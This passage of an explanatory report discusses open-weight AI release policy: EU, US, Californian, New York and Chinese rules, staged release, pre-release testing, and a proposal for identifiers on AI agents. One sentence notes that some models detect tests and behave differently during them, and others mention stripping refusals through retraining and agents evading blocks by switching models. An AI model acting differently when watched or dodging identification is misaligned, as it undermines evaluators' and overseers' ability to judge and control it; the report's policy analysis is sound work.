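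Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the weights have been published, a withdrawal or recall could only stop further downloads from the developer. The Act's voluntary code of practice applies a form of marginal-risk reasoning to security. Companies that sign it need not protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already available for download.

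Someone who modifies an open model can also become legally responsible as its provider, but only if the changes are significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model, which is far more than removing a model's refusals takes.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish them. The government used export law against Fable 5, but that law generally doesn't cover published technology, so a similar order would probably have had no legal force over weights that were already public.

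California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act. Publishing weights counts as making a model available, so these duties apply to open-weight releases. But neither law requires stronger evidence for publishing a model's weights than for hosting it.

China's draft controls would restrict exports of certain AI technologies but simplify licensing for new open-source exports. They exempt technology that open-source releases have already made public, in recognition that a government can't take back published weights.

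### Staged release

A developer can host a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. In a staged release, it gives access to a few trusted users first, then to the public through its own servers, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. Thinking Machines would also let outsiders retrain a hosted model before the weights are public.

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners had access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

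eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is enough to warn the people who maintain those projects, but probably not enough for all of them to write fixes and for users to install them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require registration for their most capable hacking models.

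The earlier calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the developer hosts the model for a first period, which reveals four in five dangers, and publishes the weights only if it finds none. The expected value is then 18.6, compared with 15 for immediate release. If hosting brought a benefit of only 6 in that period, the expected value would fall to 14.6, and immediate release would be slightly better.

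Some proposals would make the stages depend on a model's abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach, and CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that only verified users might get the weights of some future models. Meta tried to limit its first Llama model to approved researchers, but someone leaked it. Restricting downloads can delay public access, but a developer should assume the weights may eventually become public.

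### Testing before release

People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so tests of the model have to measure what people could turn it into. Thinking Machines retrained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that these versions offered no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models offer. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek and Kimi models that were already public performed about as well. The small gap with the closed model could be a reason to withhold gpt-oss-120b, so the decision depended on whether OpenAI considered that comparison more important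 than the one with public models.

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. It would allow full release only if the risk remained acceptable after someone removed the safeguards, and would suspend release if the model crossed a "red line". This turns the irreversibility argument into a practical rule, although each developer would still judge its own model.

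Testing before release can't find every danger. A better harness may later make the same weights more capable, and some models detect tests and behave differently during them. A developer can repeat its tests after releasing the weights, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

### Identifying agents after release

Ball's main proposal applies to agents that are already running. He wants each agent to have a lasting identifier, like a Social Security number, that others can check when it buys something or contacts a business. Most identifiers would be traceable to a responsible person. Agents without an owner would have their own identifiers, and any of these agents that committed crimes would lose access to lawful services and have their assets frozen.

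He opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents because it would leave even harmless ones with no lawful way to earn money. He would still bar them from activities such as buying houses or operating heavy machinery. People could still speak anonymously online, but they would have to identify themselves to rent large amounts of computing power.

The identifier could belong to one agent or to every agent that uses the same model. Ball suggests that blocking a whole model family would give AI systems that do research a reason to make their successors behave well. Such a block would also punish the programmer for a crime committed by a stranger's agent. An agent running on open weights could avoid the block by switching models, and someone could retrain a model to make its origin harder to recognise.

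Identifiers would work only where companies checked them. An agent that broke into computers would not need one, and other agents could use stolen identities, as criminals already use stolen API keys. The system would be most useful at cloud companies and payment services, which can refuse an unidentified customer before an agent starts running. Ball acknowledges that nobody is close to building such a system.
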